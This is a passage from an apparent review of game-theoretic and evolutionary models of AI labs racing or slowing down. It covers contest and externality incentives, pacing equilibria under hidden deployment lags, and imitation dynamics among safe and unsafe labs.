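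$$V \ge N\left(r + \kappa\,\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB}\right).$$

A fourth case keeps the contest but makes each lab count all the hazard its research adds. The lab then compares $V$ itself with 2.75%. In each case, labs slow down until $V$ has fallen to the hurdle:

| What drives the labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for research | Takeoff (months) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (racing) | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
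| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 37-month figure comes from putting 3.1% into the paper's formula for finishing dates. The common rule in the last row nearly stops capability research. If a rule may delay the finish by no more than a year, the best constant share is 7.7% and the risk is 47%.

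### Credit depends on the order of removal

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. That is 63 of the 69 points by which the risk falls when both the contest and the externality are removed, so the contest explains 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and then removing the contest lowers it to 6%. In this order, the contest explains 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

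The results differ so much because the two causes multiply. The racing hurdle is 0.25% × 3 × 11, or 8.25%. The factor of 3 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard reduction, and the factor of 11 because the contest raises the loss from a month's delay from 0.25% to 2.75%. Compared with the common rule's hurdle of 0.25%, the externality alone adds 0.5 percentage points and the contest alone adds 2.5. Together they add 8, so 5 of those points appear only when both are present.

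The risk follows the same pattern. Starting from 6%, the contest alone adds 27 points and the externality alone adds 6. The other 36 points arise only when both causes are present, so removing either one eliminates them, and they are attributed to whichever is removed first. In the earlier example of two labs each likely to build the same dangerous system, most of the reduction was attributed to the lab removed second, because either lab alone was nearly enough to produce the risk.

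Gan also averages the two orders, which gives the contest 65%. With two causes, this is the same as splitting the 36 shared points equally. The method is an instance of the Shapley value, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. The formula follows from a few requirements, including that the shares add up to the total and that members who contribute equally get equal shares. These requirements are sensible for sharing money, but the 65% they produce here is a convention, not a discovery about the race. It corresponds to 45 points of risk, and no change in the model lowers the risk by that amount. Removing the contest lowers it by 63 points, removing the externality by 42, and removing both by 69.

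The average also depends on how one counts the causes. The contest needs both a prize and a market that rewards early arrival. Counting these as two causes instead of one gives six orders of removal instead of two and raises their combined share of the credit from 65% to 74%, even though the race is the same.

Who counts as "others" matters even more. The common rule here maximises the labs' combined value and ignores what a catastrophe would cost the public. In the earlier liability example, outsiders lost 100 times as much as the owners. A lab that had to count losses on that scale would accept a month's delay once $V$ reached about 0.08%, even with the contest still running. That is below the common rule's hurdle, so the risk would be 6% or less, and removing the contest last would achieve almost nothing. The contest's average share would fall to between 42% and 46%. (Neither this calculation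 nor the 74% is in the paper, but both follow from its figures.)

The four risks in the table are more useful to a policymaker than any single percentage. For a policymaker who can make labs liable for the harm they cause but cannot change the market, the relevant comparison is the fall from 75% to 33%.

### A smaller danger, a weaker contest

Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25%, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for misaligned AI taking over by 2100. The common rule now lowers the risk to 4%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed last. The average is 44%, so by that measure the externality becomes the larger cause.

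The racing hurdle in this case is 1.7%, or 0.25 × 3 × 2.3. The externality still multiplies the hurdle by 3 because there are still three labs, but the contest's multiplier drops from 11 to 2.3. It drops because the scenario still assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research. If AI is less dangerous, labs have less reason to hold back, so a weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed. The fitted $\kappa$ falls to about 0.01, at which a year's head start raises a lab's odds by only 12%.

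That result is odd if $\kappa$ is meant to describe a market, because how much customers reward the first lab to arrive shouldn't depend on how likely AI is to escape human control.

If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no contest fits, because discounting and the externality alone would push labs past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers cited in the paper have medians of 5% to 10%. The risk given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these medians, which don't assume one, but they are close enough to 12% to make the contest's importance uncertain.

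### One careful lab, or more labs

If only one lab slows down, most of the benefit of a common rule is lost:

| Research share adopted | Rivals' share in response | Risk if one lab adopts it | Risk if all labs adopt it | One lab's part of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the top row, the careful lab removes nearly all of its own third of the hazard. That alone would lower the risk to about 61%. Its rivals also slow down, which lowers the risk by another four points.

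The rivals slow down because they have more to lose. With one competitor almost out of the contest, each of the other two has nearly an even chance of the prize, and its expected stake grows from $2B$ to about $2.5B$. A month's delay now loses it about 2.3% of that stake through the contest, instead of 2.5%. This depends on the prize being large. If the prize $\Pi$ were half of $B$ instead of three times $B$, that percentage would rise when a competitor dropped out, and the rivals would speed up. The main scenario is also exactly at the boundary where rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown.

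Adding labs makes the race faster, as it did for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although here each added lab brings its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. With two labs, each puts 11% of its compute into research. With three, each puts in 50%, and with four or five, each puts in the maximum of 95%. The risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so the increase in risk comes entirely from incentives.

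The paper also considers the more natural assumption that every lab adds its own fixed amount of hazard. The pull of the contest on each lab then follows the same formula as the pull towards recklessness in Polborn's model, with $\Pi/B$ in place of $\pi$. With $\Pi = 3B$, it peaks at three labs. Gan's figures imply that five labs would each put about 35% into research, less than the 50% for three, but their combined risk would still be about 87% because five hazards add up. In Polborn's model, additional careful players add no danger, so which model is closer to reality depends on whether a catastrophe could start at any lab or only at the least careful one.

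### Open source and compulsory safety spending

Complete openness would slow the labs as much as the common rule does. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead, which would end the contest. The externality would also disappear. A lab that did more research would add a third of the hazard that the same increase at all three would add, but it would also bring the shared finishing date forward by only a third as much. It would therefore compare $V/3$ with $r/3$, which gives the same hurdle as the common rule, whereas with separate frontiers it compares $V/3$ with the whole of $r$.

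The AI Futures Project suggests using a similar incentive for a narrower purpose, by requiring labs to publish the code and results of a minimum amount of safety research. A lab that used the compute meant for this research to advance capabilities would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors, because it would have to publish the results. If the requirement applied only in the US, the project would limit it to safety research, because publishing everything would also help foreign rivals.

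In practice, openness would fall well short of the ideal. Labs would restore part of the contest whenever they delayed publication or kept research private. The model also covers only the danger that AI escapes control, so it leaves out the danger that people might misuse published methods.

Safety spending is easier to impose than complete openness, but faster racing cancels part of its benefit. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the racing risk from 75% to 54%. Interpolating between the paper's other results suggests that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if the labs had kept their research share at 50%, so faster racing cancels roughly a quarter of the gain. The labs speed up because more safety knowledge leaves less hazard for a month's delay to remove, which pushes $V$ below the hurdle. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead of giving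 it more compute, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

The offset is only partial, and a 21-point drop is slightly larger than the drop one lab achieves by almost stopping its research. The paper uses this result to argue that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, can reduce risk without slowing the race.

In the 25% case, the labs put the other 75% of their compute into capability research and leave none for customers. They can do this because their payoff doesn't include any value from serving customers. For the same reason, a lab that could choose its own safety share would move all the compute it uses for customers into safety research. The model prevents this only by fixing the share.

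### How far to trust the numbers

The AI Futures Project offered its inputs "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to align. The inputs are three leading companies, an 18-month takeoff, and a risk of 75% at full speed or about 40% if assessors can hold each lab to a risk limit. Gan likewise presents the results as a scenario rather than an estimate.

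The 40% figure also depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is. The paper treats the risk limit as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and works out how productive the research must be for such a pause to lower the risk that far. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), acknowledges that nobody knows the true value. If it were zero, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. At three quarters of the assumed value, racing labs go to the 95% limit and the risk is 89%.

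The split between the causes is less sensitive to timing. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes labs choose 50%, and the paper's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. But if $\kappa$ stays at 0.075, a shorter takeoff makes the race faster, and the contest's share is still about 91% when the contest is removed first and 65% on average.

A bigger problem is that Gan calculates the contest's strength as a remainder. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, calculates $V$ at that speed, and attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the externality can't explain. Half is a plausible share. Another companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), reports that OpenAI put about half of its compute spending into research and development in 2025. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute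 budget on things other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, although that includes serving free users. Changing the assumed share to 25% or 75% hardly affects the split when the contest goes first.

Other causes of speed could produce the same remainder. For example, the labs might believe the hazard was one eleventh of its true size, putting the full-speed risk at about 12% instead of 75%. Even with no contest, each would then put half its compute into research, and the real risk would still be 75%. These labs would be indistinguishable from labs racing for a prize in the data the model is fitted to, but the remedies would be different. Better evidence about risk would slow the mistaken labs, while labs that already understood the risk would need a change in the prize or a common rule. Founders' ambitions, bonuses and pressure from investors could also make up part of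 the remainder.

Some direct evidence suggests that labs see themselves as competing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads Anthropic's share-offering document as saying that the company won't slow down on its own and will lose to rivals if it fails to automate AI research. This supports including a contest in the model, but it doesn't give a value for $\kappa$.

The model also leaves out customer revenue, which is a serious omission. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice its $8.9 billion compute bill, and had more demand than it could serve. A lab in that position could sell some of the compute it freed by slowing its research, so it would lose less from delay than the model implies. But customers might leave as soon as the lab's AI systems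 fell behind, in which case it would lose more. The model can't show which effect is larger.

Revenue also pays for the compute. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) explains that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending commitments. Under the common rule, compute doubles every six months for 69 months, a nearly 2,900-fold increase, but capability research gets almost none of it, and it is hard to see who would pay for that. Slower compute growth doesn't change the split much, though. If compute doubles every 20 months instead, the contest still explains 89% of the gap if removed first.

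Finally, each lab has to keep the same research share throughout. It can't hurry through the safer early stage and slow down for the last few months, when most of the danger arises. The AI Futures Project criticises constant limits on research compute because most of the delay they cause comes at low capability levels. The 47% risk under a one-year limit on delay is therefore probably higher than it would be under a well-timed rule.

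In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms choose when to stop for good, and the danger ends once all of them have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, the race goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a firm would go if it wrongly assumed its rival's technology would stay at its current level. If firms see a rival stop only after a delay, each tries to outlast the other, and the race can go beyond that upper limit.

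## When one lab's slowdown can hold: races in which rivals react

The models discussed so far leave a lab little room to slow down, watch its rival and then decide whether to stay slow. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment. They wrote the paper after several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace. They ask when firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe speed without a government forcing them to.

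### Capability, safety and profit

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so one unit of capability is what a firm builds in one unit of time at full speed. A safety threshold, representing the progress of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard is either constant or grows with the firm's distance above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

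Risk depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a follower can race to catch up without adding any danger. If the leader pauses while above the threshold, its existing system remains dangerous until safety catches up. In this model, pacing means moving along the threshold at speed $g$, which carries no risk.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability $A$ whose rival has capability $B$ earns profits at the rate $e^{\alpha A - \beta B}$. A firm's own capability affects its profits more than its rival's does ($\alpha > \beta$), so both firms earn more when they advance together. In the paper's main example, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1, $g$ is 0.5 and the discount rate $r$ is 3. Profits then grow at a rate of 1 when both firms race and 0.5 when both pace.

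If the hazard grows with distance, two racing firms face more danger the longer they race. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this with the effective hazard $h$, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing hazard.

### Two cutoffs

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth $P$ to each of them and racing forever is worth $R$, where

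$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + h}.$$

In the example, $P$ is 0.4 and $R$ is $1/(2+h)$, so the two are equal when $h$ is 0.5. The paper's main theorem has this cutoff and a higher one:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing, and no lasting pacing from a level start at the threshold |
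| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Pacing, but no longer racing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both firms pacing. Racing raises the growth of both firms' profits by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, and the hazard acts like extra discounting. If the hazard is smaller than the extra growth, both firms prefer the race. In any case, neither firm could force the other to keep a slower pace, because a firm that races from a level start gets at least $R$ whatever its rival does.

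A leader that slows down alone gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ of its own growth, while its rival keeps advancing and hurts it as much as before. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, the upper cutoff. The gap between the cutoffs is $(1-g)\beta$, so the middle region exists only because a rival's progress hurts the firm. If $\beta$ were zero, a firm would have the same reason to slow down whatever its rival did.

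The theorem covers equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current position (the two capabilities and the threshold) and is its best choice from every position, including those where one firm is ahead. This matters for the last row. If two firms are exactly level and one is certain to race, the other can't lower the danger by slowing down, so racing remains a best reply however high the hazard is. But a firm that was ahead at such a hazard would want to slow down, so its rival has no reason to believe that it would race in every position.

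Two papers from December 2025 are more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that when a catastrophe would hit every player alike, the harm cancels out of their decisions and deters nobody. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concludes that the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate. The harm does cancel out when someone else will take the same risk anyway, as with the two firms that are level, but not when a leader's own speed determines the risk or when the rival would slow down in response. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* allows for both exceptions.

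### The same labs, racing or pacing

One example in the paper shows how much depends on the rival's response. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle region. The leader is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of a follower that is racing to catch up. If the leader paces, the gap closes at a rate of 0.5, so the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time.

If the follower then goes on racing and the leader joins in, the slowdown has been worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its initial profit. Racing from the beginning would have been worth 0.3448, so the leader regrets slowing down. If the follower paces once it is level, the same slowdown is worth 0.3699. (The last figure is not in the paper but comes from its formulas.)

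In both cases, the labs have the same profits, face the same danger and would rather end up pacing. The leader's choice depends on how likely it thinks the follower is to pace after catching up. With these payoffs, slowing down is the better choice if the leader puts that probability above about 17%. At a hazard of 0.8, the threshold rises to 46%.

In the middle region, as in the assurance game, the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the labs reach, so even an analyst who knew everything about both labs, the prize and the hazard couldn't say whether they will race. A public commitment, a trusted inspection or a period of visible restraint might move them to the other equilibrium without changing any payoff. The model doesn't explain how such a move would happen, because in each equilibrium the labs' expectations are already settled and correct.

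### When it is too late to slow down

The pacing equilibrium doesn't lead to pacing from every starting position. A follower keeps racing until it catches up, so a leader with a lead of $G$ has to slow down alone for $G/(1-g)$ units of time before mutual restraint can begin. If the lead is large, the benefit comes too late to be worth the lost profit. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader in the example slows down only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a larger lead it races forever, even though its rival would have slowed down too after catching up.

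In the one-off race of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead made the leader safer, because it could take more precautions and still win. Here the leader earns more for as long as it stays ahead, rather than winning a prize for finishing, and a slowdown uses up its lead. Above the upper cutoff, losing the lead no longer deters the leader, and a leader at the threshold slows down however large its lead is.

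Labs may also keep racing because safety is too far behind. Suppose they are level but already past the threshold. They could pause until safety caught up, but they would be in danger the whole time. At a constant hazard of 0.9, pausing is worthwhile only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Beyond that, both race on, even in the pacing equilibrium. A higher hazard at first widens this margin, to about 0.17 at a hazard of 5, and then narrows it, because labs that expect a disaster before safety can catch up have little to gain by waiting. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin* in which the danger persists after firms stop, Fudenberg and Koh describe a similar "nothing left to lose" effect.

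A leader above the threshold may also put off slowing down. In another of the paper's examples, safety advances at a rate of 0.9 and the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. The leader still does best to race a little further before it pauses and lets the follower catch up. A lab that is speeding up may therefore still plan to slow down later.

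All these distances are illustrative, because nobody has calibrated the model's unit of time. If the unit were a year, a margin of 0.06 would be about three weeks of full-speed work. But a discount rate of 3 would then mean that a company valued a profit due in a year at only 5% of the same profit today, and few companies are that impatient.

### Threats, turns and worst cases

So far, each firm's choice has depended only on the current position. If firms can also react to past moves, they can use a grim trigger, in which both pace until one races, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for hazards that never exceed the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers both pacing to both racing. The result also holds for profit functions other than the one in the example.

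This model also bears on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises public debate for mostly assuming that it is. In the model, two labs that can see each other's speed and start level at the threshold never face that dilemma. Below a hazard of 0.5 they both prefer to race, and above it pacing can hold. The public might still suffer badly when both labs prefer to race, because racing above the threshold at any constant hazard eventually ends in disaster. Better communication between the labs would not help in that case, since they already agree. Making them count the public's losses would help, and the paper notes that this would make pacing easier to sustain.

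An outcome that benefits both firms isn't always safe, though. When the hazard is constant and the firms are patient enough ($r + h$ below $\alpha$), the middle region contains equilibria in which both firms earn more than they would by pacing. In these equilibria, the firms take turns racing above the threshold while the other waits, and each can rely on getting its turn because any cheating would set off an endless race. An agreement between labs could work the same way, with both keeping to it and profiting while everyone else bears a risk that pacing would have avoided.

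The paper also derives limits that apply to every equilibrium, including those that depend on history. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount heavily enough that $r + h$ exceeds $(\alpha^2+\beta^2)/(\alpha-\beta)$, perpetual racing is the only outcome from a level start at the threshold. This result doesn't cover the main example, where $r + h$ is at most 3.5 and would have to exceed 5.

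A second result limits how likely a disaster can be by any given date, provided $r$ is above $\alpha$ and $g$ is above one half. (The main example also falls just outside this result, because $g$ is exactly one half.) A firm that pauses is partly protected, because its rival would also lose everything in a disaster and so has its own reason to let safety catch up. Pausing therefore guarantees the firm some minimum profit, and every equilibrium must give each firm at least that much. A path with too much danger would not generate enough profit, so it cannot be an equilibrium.

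This limit can be very loose. If $g$ is 0.9, the hazard is constant, and the other values are those of the example, the upper cutoff is 0.2. But putting these values into the paper's formulas shows that the payoff a firm can secure by pausing exceeds its payoff from racing only when the hazard is above roughly 14. Up to that point, the limit allows as much danger as an all-out race. The guarantee that holds in every equilibrium is therefore weak, and most of the hope for restraint in this model depends on the firms reaching a good equilibrium.

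### Progress that rivals cannot see

Labs build systems months before they release them, and rivals may know little about what is happening inside the lab. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag $L$, the time between building a capability and deploying it. In their model, rivals can't see a capability until it is deployed, and it brings no profit or danger before then.

The lag gives a cheat time to build a lead. Suppose both firms have agreed to pace and one secretly races. Its rival goes on pacing for $L$ units of time, and by the time it notices and starts racing too, the cheat is ahead by $(1-g)L$. The cheat keeps this lead, because the rival can't go faster than full speed. With a constant hazard $h$ and the values in the example, cheating is worth

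$$\frac{1}{1.5+h} - e^{-(1.5+h)L}\left(\frac{1}{1.5+h}-\frac{1}{2+h}\right).$$

Pacing is worth 0.4. Setting the two equal gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive. The next table compares it with the largest lead at which a leader at the threshold would slow down when everything is visible. Both columns come from the paper's formulas, which it does not work through for these values:

| Constant hazard | Value of racing | Largest lead at which the leader slows down | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
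|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | Any | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.61. A firm that cheated for that long would gain a lead of 0.30 and earn about 36% more than it would in a level race. At a hazard of 0.6, a lag of 0.09 is enough to make cheating worthwhile, because the firms gain less from pacing and a smaller gain from cheating outweighs it. Once the hazard reaches 1, a firm would do no better by cheating than by pacing, even if it were never caught.

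If the lag is longer than the limit in the table, the labs do end up in something like a prisoner's dilemma. The lag alone causes this, because the labs, their profits and the hazard are the same as before. A lab could therefore gain by letting others see its internal progress before release. The paper suggests using embedded evaluators, outside experts who follow research inside the company, and gives the example of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems.

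The model's assumption that a system is harmless until its developer deploys it is hard to accept. Labs that pace with a lag of $L$ keep their internal systems $gL$ above what the safety threshold would allow in public, or 0.30 above it with a lag of 0.61. If an AI system can escape control or do damage inside the lab, this is not safe, and labs that want to avoid the danger would have to hold back what they build as well as what they release.

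### Doubts about the rival

A lab may also worry that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models this case by supposing that each firm is either rational or a "crazy type" that always races. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay.

Two rational firms can stop racing in two ways. Both might stop on the same date without waiting for proof that the other has stopped, or one might stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it can undermine stopping together, because a firm loses less by racing past the common date, waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped, and then stopping slightly ahead.

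In the paper's example, the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1, the own-profit rate is 0.5 and the rival effect is 0.25. If each firm is sure that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in a stop as long as news takes less than 15 units of time on average. If each firm instead thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is rational, the outcome depends on the average delay in news. Above 2.3, the two can still stop together. Between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. An 8% chance can be enough for the firms to stop because, in this example, a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

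Even when news is fast enough, two rational firms might still race forever. If the odds that the rival is rational are twice what a firm needs to stop first, the probability of this is up to 25%.

This result is awkward for policy because a modest improvement in monitoring could destroy an agreement that had worked on trust. But it may not apply to every agreement. The harm arises only when firms doubt each other's rationality, and the model also assumes that stopping is permanent. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can speed up again and don't doubt each other's rationality, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain.

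### More labs, costly safety and disputed danger

Both papers study two firms. The upper limit on the race in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops, because a firm that stops then knows that the rest will notice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no such extension. The obstacle is that one lab that races sets the frontier for everyone, so the restraint of the others no longer lowers the danger. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the leader needed to be 17% sure that its rival would hold back. With four independent rivals and the same payoffs, it would have to be about 64% sure of each one. More labs may also change the payoffs, as they do in Gan's model.

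In the model, the safety threshold advances without anyone paying for it, but real safety research has to be funded. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the value of pacing rises from 0.400 to 0.417 for each firm, whether or not that firm contributed to the improvement. If one firm paid for all of it, half the benefit would go to its rival, so the firms would probably spend too little on it. The threshold might also advance more slowly when the labs slow down, since some safety research needs access to the most capable systems.

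Faster safety progress favours pacing here. At a $g$ of 0.6, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. More safety research made the labs in Gan's model race faster, but here the safe speed is the speed of safety research, so faster research means a lab gives up less speed by pacing itself. The effect is limited when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, because the middle region remains even if safety advances at almost full speed. With the example's other values, it then runs from about 2 to 4 units of hazard per unit of distance.

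The most doubtful assumption may be that both labs know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose lab A believes it is 0.9, lab B believes it is 0.3, and each knows what the other thinks. B values racing at 0.435 and pacing at 0.4, so it races, and pacing fails however worried A is. When the labs start level, lasting restraint requires both to believe the hazard is above the lower cutoff. The less worried lab therefore decides the outcome, much as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model.

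Which lab is ahead matters too. If A believed the hazard was 1.5 and had a lead of 0.1, it would slow down even though it knew that B would not. But B would catch up after 0.2 units of time, and A could then do nothing about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two rival states, also gives each player its own risk threshold for pausing. In one case, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe while the other side races.

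Persuading the sceptical lab would therefore do more good than further alarming the worried one. This may be difficult, because surviving a race looks like evidence that racing is safe. If a lab initially thought hazards of 0.3 and 1.5 were equally likely, then after racing for one unit of time without a disaster, it would put the chance of the higher hazard at only 23%.

Shared uncertainty also makes racing more attractive, even when the average estimate of the hazard is the same. If both labs think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.5, the average is 0.9, but racing is worth as much to them as it would be at a known hazard of 0.78. Most of the profit they expect from racing comes from the case in which the hazard turns out to be low, so a lab that cares only about profit gives that case extra weight.

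### One firm, one discount rate

Each firm in the model also has a single aim and a single discount rate. The discount rate doesn't affect which equilibria exist when the hazard is constant, but when the hazard grows with distance, impatient firms give less weight to the greater danger later in the race. In the paper's example of such a hazard, the effective hazard is 0.9 at a discount rate of 3. At a rate of 7, it would be about 0.47, and the firms would move from the middle region to the one in which they only race, even with the same technology and the same rival. If bonuses or the next funding round made a lab's managers that much more impatient than its owners, the lab would race where the owners would have been willing to pace.

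Even a patient lab has to get through the first part of a slowdown. In the example with a lead of 0.1, the leader's profits stay flat while its rival catches up. By the time the two are level, the leader's profits are 18% lower than if it had raced, and it still hasn't seen whether the rival will pace. The leader in the model has no difficulty waiting, but a real chief executive would have to explain those figures to a board that may not share her view of the rival.

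## Repeated races: selection among strategies, human players and language models

In the models so far, every lab decides whether to slow down by working out what it would gain or lose. Real companies often just copy whichever rival seems to be doing well, and those that fall too far behind run out of money. Unsafe speed could therefore spread through an industry without anyone weighing the danger or wanting the result.

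### Copying the winners

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this process with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players imitate more successful players. A hundred labs race in pairs over $W$ development rounds. A safe lab pays a cost $c$ each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe lab pays nothing and moves at a higher speed $s$. The two share a market income $b$ every round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize $B$, which they split if they tie. A lab that is unsafe throughout has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race.

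In the paper's main example, the prize is 10,000, a race takes 100 rounds at safe speed, and unsafe labs move 1.5 times as fast. The market income is so small by comparison that it can be ignored. Each lab's average income per round is then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Lab is unsafe** | $150(1-p)$ | $75(1-p)$ |

An unsafe lab that beats a safe one wins the whole prize after about 67 rounds, an average of 150 a round before allowing for setbacks.

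From time to time, a lab compares its income $f_A$ with another lab's income $f_B$ and copies that lab's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly income guides imitation. Suppose $p$ is 60%, $\beta$ is 0.1 and half the labs are safe. Safe labs then earn 25 on average and unsafe labs earn 45. A safe lab that looks at an unsafe one copies it 88% of the time, while an unsafe lab that looks at a safe one copies it only 12% of the time. At this level of risk, unsafe labs earn more whatever the mix, so the whole population ends up unsafe. Each lab then earns 30 a round, when all of them could have earned 50 by being safe. No lab ever compares those two figures. Each one sees only that some other lab is doing better than it is.

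### When private and common interest conflict

Labs do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 50 is more than $75(1-p)$. In general, the condition is

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Selection has a different test. Safety tends to take over when a safe lab earns more than an unsafe one against a rival that is equally likely to be either. This gives

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

With a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%, and they divide races into three zones:

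| Risk of setback | All safe | All unsafe | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (innovation zone) | 50 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 60% (dilemma zone) | 50 | 30 | Unsafe |
| 90% (compliance zone) | 50 | 7.5 | Safe |

Private and common interests conflict only in the middle zone. Most of that zone is a prisoner's dilemma, but above a risk of 67% it is an assurance game. At 70%, an unsafe lab earns 45 against a safe rival, but would earn 50 by being safe. Safety still loses in the long run, because safe labs earn more than unsafe ones only while they make up more than 82% of the population. A few chance switches are enough to push their share below that level, and it would take a great many to bring it back.

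The dilemma zone grows with the number of labs in each race, because with more labs it is more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins. With five labs, the zone runs from 33% to 94%.

Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues include a conditional strategy that starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Against an unsafe rival, it falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, because both then move at the same speed. It loses the prize, just as an always-safe lab would. The cheat in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps its lead for the same reason.

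In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) gave safe labs a stronger response. A safe lab can punish an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, which slows both labs by the same amount. If the punishment is harsh enough to stop both labs, safety spreads whenever $p$ is above $1 - 1/s$, and the dilemma zone disappears. Unsafe labs can then no longer profit from safe ones, so which strategy spreads depends only on how well each does against its own kind. However, this version has only two labs in each race, and a third competitor would win if a lab stopped both itself and its rival.

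### When enforcing safety lowers welfare

In the innovation zone, a rule forcing every lab to be safe would make the labs poorer. At a risk of 20%, it would cut their average income from 60 to 50. Punishment can also make labs poorer, which is why the 2020 paper calls it "a double-edged sword". The paper finds that rewarding safe labs avoids this problem.

This result depends on what the model counts as welfare, which is the labs' average income. The setback harms only the lab that has it. If each setback also cost outsiders something, the comparison could easily change. In the 20% example, outside harm worth more than a third of the prize would make safety the better collective outcome. (That figure is not in the paper but follows from its payoffs.)

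The result also depends on averaging income over rounds. Two unsafe labs share the same prize as two safe ones, but they finish in two thirds of the time, so their income per round is 50% higher. Averaging makes sense if each race leads straight into the next. If the prize can be won only once, finishing 33 rounds earlier may be worth very little, and the innovation zone would then shrink or vanish.

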